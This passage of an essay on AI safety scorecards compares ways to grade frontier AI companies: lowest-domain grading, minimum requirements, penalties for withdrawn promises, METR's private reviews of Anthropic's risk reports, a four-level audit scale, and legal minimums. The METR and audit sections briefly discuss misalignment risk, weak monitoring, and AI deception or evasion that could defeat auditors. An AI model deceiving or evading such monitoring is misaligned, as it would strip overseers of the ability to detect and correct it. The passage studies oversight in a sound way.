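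FLI's plain average would give a B+ to a company with five As and an F for existential safety. A grader can prevent this by using the lowest domain grade as the overall grade. On this view, a company with excellent whistleblower protection and no plan for controlling its AI is simply unprepared. The table applies the rule to the July 2026 grades:

| Company | FLI's overall grade | Lowest domain grade | Domains with an F |
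|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ | 0 |
| OpenAI | C | D+ | 0 |
| Google DeepMind | C | D | 0 |
| Meta | D+ | F | 1 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | 2 |
| Z.ai | D- | F | 3 |
| xAI | F | F | 3 |
| DeepSeek | F | F | 4 |
| Mistral | F | F | 5 |

Anthropic and OpenAI would share first place with a D+, which is hard to present as praise. To improve that result, both would have to shift their attention to existential safety, which is the lowest grade, or tied for lowest, at all nine companies. Publishing more documents about other matters would not raise their result.

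The information lost is mostly about the companies at the bottom of the table. Six companies get an F, so Meta looks no better than Mistral, even though Meta failed one domain and Mistral failed five. Meta's F for existential safety would also have hidden the progress it made in 2026, so a manager who had argued for answering FLI's survey would have had no better grade to point to. Printing the number of failed domains next to the grade, as in the last column, would restore much of this information.

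The lowest grade is also less reliable than an average. It depends on fewer opinions, and the lowest of six imprecise grades tends to be too low, for the same reason that SaferAI's peer ceiling tends to be too high. A company that considers existential risk far-fetched could also dismiss the whole result. Without the existential risk domain, the lowest grades would be a C+ for Anthropic, a C for OpenAI, a C- for Google DeepMind, a D- for Meta and an F for the other five. No company would get above a C+, but Anthropic would be first again.

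A milder rule would cap the overall grade at one full letter above the weakest domain. The imaginary company with five As would then get a D instead of a B+. In July 2026, this rule would have changed only Meta's grade, from a D+ to a D. It closes the loophole before anybody uses it and keeps most of the distinctions between companies, but it leaves Anthropic in first place with a C+.

### Minimum requirements and fixed standards

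A grader could drop letters altogether and list which companies meet each of several minimum requirements. FLI's evidence from July 2026 shows how much depends on the choice of requirement:

| Requirement | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| A published safety framework | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI |
| A whistleblowing policy published in full | Anthropic, OpenAI |
| A quantitative plan that limits the chance of losing control | None |

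If the framework were the only requirement, xAI would pass and could call itself approved. If the quantitative plan were the only one, all nine companies would fail, and none would get credit for an easier first step. Including both easy and hard requirements avoids these problems, as long as the grader reports each one separately. Readers could still count the passes, which would put Anthropic and OpenAI joint first here. A company that had passed everything would also have no reason to improve, like a Los Angeles restaurant that already has an A.

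The Future of Life Institute (FLI) could also publish its six domain grades without an overall grade, so that nobody could cite an official first place. But FLI found that Anthropic led five of the six domains, so a journalist could still easily name a winner from the table. FLI would also lose its most quotable criticism, that no company scored above a C+.

Another option is to show how far each company falls short of a fixed standard. If the standard is an A, worth 4.0 points, Anthropic fell 1.34 points short in July 2026 and OpenAI fell 1.72 short. The average shortfall of the three leaders was 1.65 points in December 2025 and 1.68 in July 2026, so as a group they had made no progress. This measure gives even the first-place company, which cannot improve its rank, something to improve. A shortfall is also hard to use in advertising.

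However, somebody has to choose the standard. Nobody knows what would be enough for existential safety, so a company that fully meets the standard might still be unable to control superintelligence.

### How the Big Oil Reality Check fails everyone

Oil Change International, which campaigns for an end to fossil fuels, already grades oil and gas companies in a way that makes none of them look good. Its report *Big Oil Reality Check* (Tong and Trout, 2024) assesses eight large American and European producers against ten criteria. These include ending oil and gas exploration, reducing production every year until 2030 and ending lobbying against climate policy. Each company gets one of five ratings on each criterion, from "Grossly Insufficient" to "Fully Aligned".

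Tong and Trout consider the ten criteria the bare minimum for compatibility with the Paris climate agreement, and they warn that even a company that met them all might not be doing enough. This makes it difficult for any company to present a good result as an endorsement. Tong and Trout also give no overall grade.

The full results are on the web page for Oil Change International's *Big Oil Reality Check*. Adding up the 80 ratings gives:

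| Rating | Number |
|---|---|
| Fully aligned | 0 |
| Close to aligned | 0 |
| Partially aligned | 1 |
| Insufficient | 16 |
| Grossly insufficient | 63 |

The Italian company Eni got the only "Partially aligned" rating, for its emissions targets. Eni could truthfully advertise that it was the only company rated above "Insufficient" on anything, but anyone who checked would find that it had failed the other nine criteria. Chevron, ConocoPhillips and ExxonMobil got the lowest rating on all ten. National Observer's *‘No evidence’ Big Oil is serious on climate, report finds* reported that all eight companies were failing and that the American ones were the "worst of the worst". Oil Change International had therefore shamed the worst companies without holding up any company as a good example.

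There is little evidence that the companies changed as a result. BankTrack recorded that all eight companies in the 2020 edition failed most of the ten criteria. In 2024 the eight companies listed, with ConocoPhillips in place of Repsol, also failed most of them. By then, six of the eight had explicit goals to increase production, and the group was on course to produce 17% more oil and gas in 2030 than in 2023.

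When it launched the earlier edition, Oil Change International took the companies' new net-zero pledges as a sign that public pressure was working. But the pledges predated the scorecard, and Tong and Trout found that some companies had since gone back on them.

The scorecard has gained support from campaigners. About 30 organisations worked with Oil Change International on the earlier edition, and the later one had more than 200 supporters by its own count (Oil Change International, 2024). Most of them probably already opposed new drilling. Tong and Trout address governments and investors because they do not expect oil companies to phase out their own products. The fairest test is therefore whether a government or investor acted on the ratings, and it is hard to find a case where one clearly did.

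A finer scale would have shown more. In 2023 the World Benchmarking Alliance, which compares companies on social and environmental goals, also condemned the oil industry's plans but reported some progress on human rights. Oil Change International put all eight companies it graded in the bottom two categories on human rights. The two groups used different criteria, but the alliance may have seen improvements that Oil Change International's scale was too coarse to record.

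An AI scorecard closely modeled on the Big Oil Reality Check would require companies to stop developing more powerful models. Every frontier developer would fail, and the grader would have abandoned the middle course for open opposition. Kelly Trout was content with that position on oil, and said of the earlier edition, "An arsonist pledging to light a few less fires is still an arsonist." An AI grader who wants companies to answer a survey would probably need some criteria they can meet while staying in business.

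### Marking down broken promises

FLI raised Anthropic's framework grade in the first edition after the company dropped its pause commitment. A grader could instead deduct points whenever a company withdraws a safety promise. Suppose FLI had taken a full letter off the framework grades of the four companies that weakened or dropped their pause commitments. Each would have lost a sixth of a point overall:

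2.66 − 1/6 = 2.49

Anthropic would have kept both its first place and its C+. Taking a full letter off the overall score would be much harsher:

| Company | Published score | Score after the penalty | Grade after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 1.66 | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 1.28 | D |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 1.01 | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | 0.32 | F |

Meta would rank last of the nine, just below Mistral's 0.33, even though Meta has a safety framework and Mistral does not. With a penalty this large, a company can best protect its score by making no promises.

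A better rule would give no credit to companies without a pause commitment and deduct a little extra from those that withdrew theirs. The grader should also count promises that a company breaks without announcing it. Mistral and Z.ai, for example, never published the frameworks they promised in Seoul. Companies might still make fewer promises under this rule, but that matters less if they would not have kept the missing ones.

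Someone also has to decide what counts as a withdrawal. Mowshowitz describes an exchange in October 2026 between Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Two of Calvin's nine complaints were that Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment and that it had written a separate framework to comply with the law. Calvin said this framework had no binding rules on internal use of models. Amodei defended both changes as necessary for flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three of the other issues better, and listed things it had done for safety to its own disadvantage, such as supporting California's law and strictly filtering biological requests.

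A grader could publish a dated list of this kind for every company, with the company's reply beside each entry. Readers could then judge whether a change was a betrayal or a sensible revision. The list would take more work than a letter grade, and few people would read all of it.

### Banning promotional use

A grader could forbid companies from using their grades in advertising. Consumer Reports, a US nonprofit that tests products, traditionally did this to protect its reputation for independence. Such a ban is hard to enforce. In 1983 a US appeals court let a vacuum cleaner manufacturer quote praise from Consumer Reports in television commercials.

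A ban would probably achieve even less for AI scorecards, because the companies do not seem to advertise their grades. It would also not apply to the journalists, investors and admirers who repeat the ranking. FLI has more control over its own wording. If it published only sentences such as "no company passed, and Anthropic came closest", anyone who quoted them would repeat the criticism too.

### What private access adds

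Most of the evidence available to graders is what companies have chosen to publish, however the graders combine the results. METR, which tests models and reviews companies' safety claims, has also seen unpublished material. In October 2026, its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. The review was based on Anthropic's internal report, which contained material missing from the public version.

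Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's safeguards or training would have prevented one. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested, so a grader who had seen only the public report would probably have been too generous. The review also shows why low risk today should not earn a company a high safety grade. If a company's models are harmless only because they are weak, that protection disappears as they improve.

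That may already be happening in AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe had been low, but thought Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

Private access can also help a company's case. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic report and found its evidence too weak to show that the risk from automated research was very low. METR still agreed with the conclusion, partly because of its own tests of the model. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", which a reader of the published summary could easily have missed.

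The public cannot check most of this. In the October review, Anthropic had the right to cut any passage or veto publication, though it cut nothing. It used similar powers over METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacting most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers. That is a good safety reason, but a company with something to hide would say the same. METR could publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing.

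Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to hold it to account. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR.

METR's reviews since then partly answer the charge of closeness, because METR published several findings that Anthropic would not have wanted. They do not answer the point about authority. 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* ("Anthropic gives six METR staff employee-like internal access, with no veto over publication of risk analysis") that Anthropic widened METR's access in October. But Anthropic granted that access voluntarily, and METR would find it hard to insist on keeping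 it if the company changed its mind.

A scorecard also needs comparable evidence from every company. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot study of the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, comes closest so far, but the other five companies in FLI's July index did not take part. Graders who used such studies without adjusting for who took part could penalise companies for letting METR in. The simplest remedy is to make an outside review one of the minimum requirements, so that any company that refuses a review fails that requirement.

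### Four levels of audit

Graders would also need to tell readers how thoroughly somebody had checked each company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose a scale for this. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, leads AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes independent audits of AI companies. The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
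|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Weeks to a few months | One AI system, tested from outside, and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2 | Months | Some of the models' inner workings, decision records, staff interviews | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3 | Several years | All models, and any process or decision | Elaborate deception that defeats the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
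| AAL-4 | Continuous | Everything, with hardware checks and surprise inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they considered the two highest levels not yet feasible, and thought AAL-3 might be possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year if investment began soon. They call their cost estimates very uncertain. On those figures, auditing all nine companies in FLI's index at AAL-1 would cost:

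9 × $300,000 = $2.7 million

9 × $600,000 = $5.4 million

That cost is small for the industry but large for a nonprofit with volunteer reviewers. If the companies pay, auditors have a reason to please them. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships at every assurance level, and at AAL-3 they would require someone other than the company to pay. Several co-authors work for METR or SaferAI, which could gain work from more auditing, though this does not make the proposal wrong.

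A company could also use an audit as a stronger endorsement than a C+. At AAL-1, auditors might report that they found no evidence that a system could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. The company could quote this without mentioning that the auditors had tested one system for three weeks. Printing the level beside every finding would help, but most readers would need the level explained.

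An audit probably won't settle the matter for people who doubt that anyone can control superintelligence. Even at AAL-3, auditors could overlook unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment methods. But a halt would need inspectors who could catch a company or country secretly training a forbidden model. Brundage and colleagues designed AAL-4 partly for this kind of work, such as verifying an agreement between the United States and China.

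### When the law sets the minimum

A company can ignore a failing grade more easily than a fine, but legislators can take a practice that a scorecard shows is feasible at one company and require it of all of them. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI already publish their whistleblowing policies in full, so legislators have little reason to accept that other large developers cannot. Once a practice is required, a careful company is not at a disadvantage to its rivals for following it, and graders can move on to a harder one.

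For its July index, the Future of Life Institute matched its indicators to provisions in four sets of rules, though it left reviewers free to set their own thresholds:

- California's SB 53, already in force, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it.
- New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.
- Illinois's SB 315 was among the state laws that FLI described in July as already in force or due to take effect.
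- The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary. Companies can sign it to show how they comply with the AI Act, which is binding.

The penalties vary enormously. California's limit is $1 million per violation, whereas the European Commission, according to The Next Web, has been able since August 2026 to fine AI providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in annual sales, the maximum would be:

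3% × €10 billion = €300 million

California's law sets a minimum for paperwork more than for safety. A company largely decides for itself how much risk to accept, so it could obey the law with a framework that SaferAI would score very low. Enforcement also gives companies a reason to promise less, which may be why Anthropic keeps its legal framework separate from its more ambitious voluntary policy. Graders could mark which of a company's promises a regulator can enforce.

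Congress could also remove the state requirements. Mowshowitz reports that a draft federal bill by Anthropic, leaked in 2026, would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. Such a proposal fits naturally under FLI's policy engagement indicator, and a grader who wants strong legal minimums should probably weight it heavily.

None of these laws would do much about the worst grades in the index. The Future of Life Institute points out that the leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover a company's strategy for existential risk, so a company can get an F for existential safety without breaking any of these rules.
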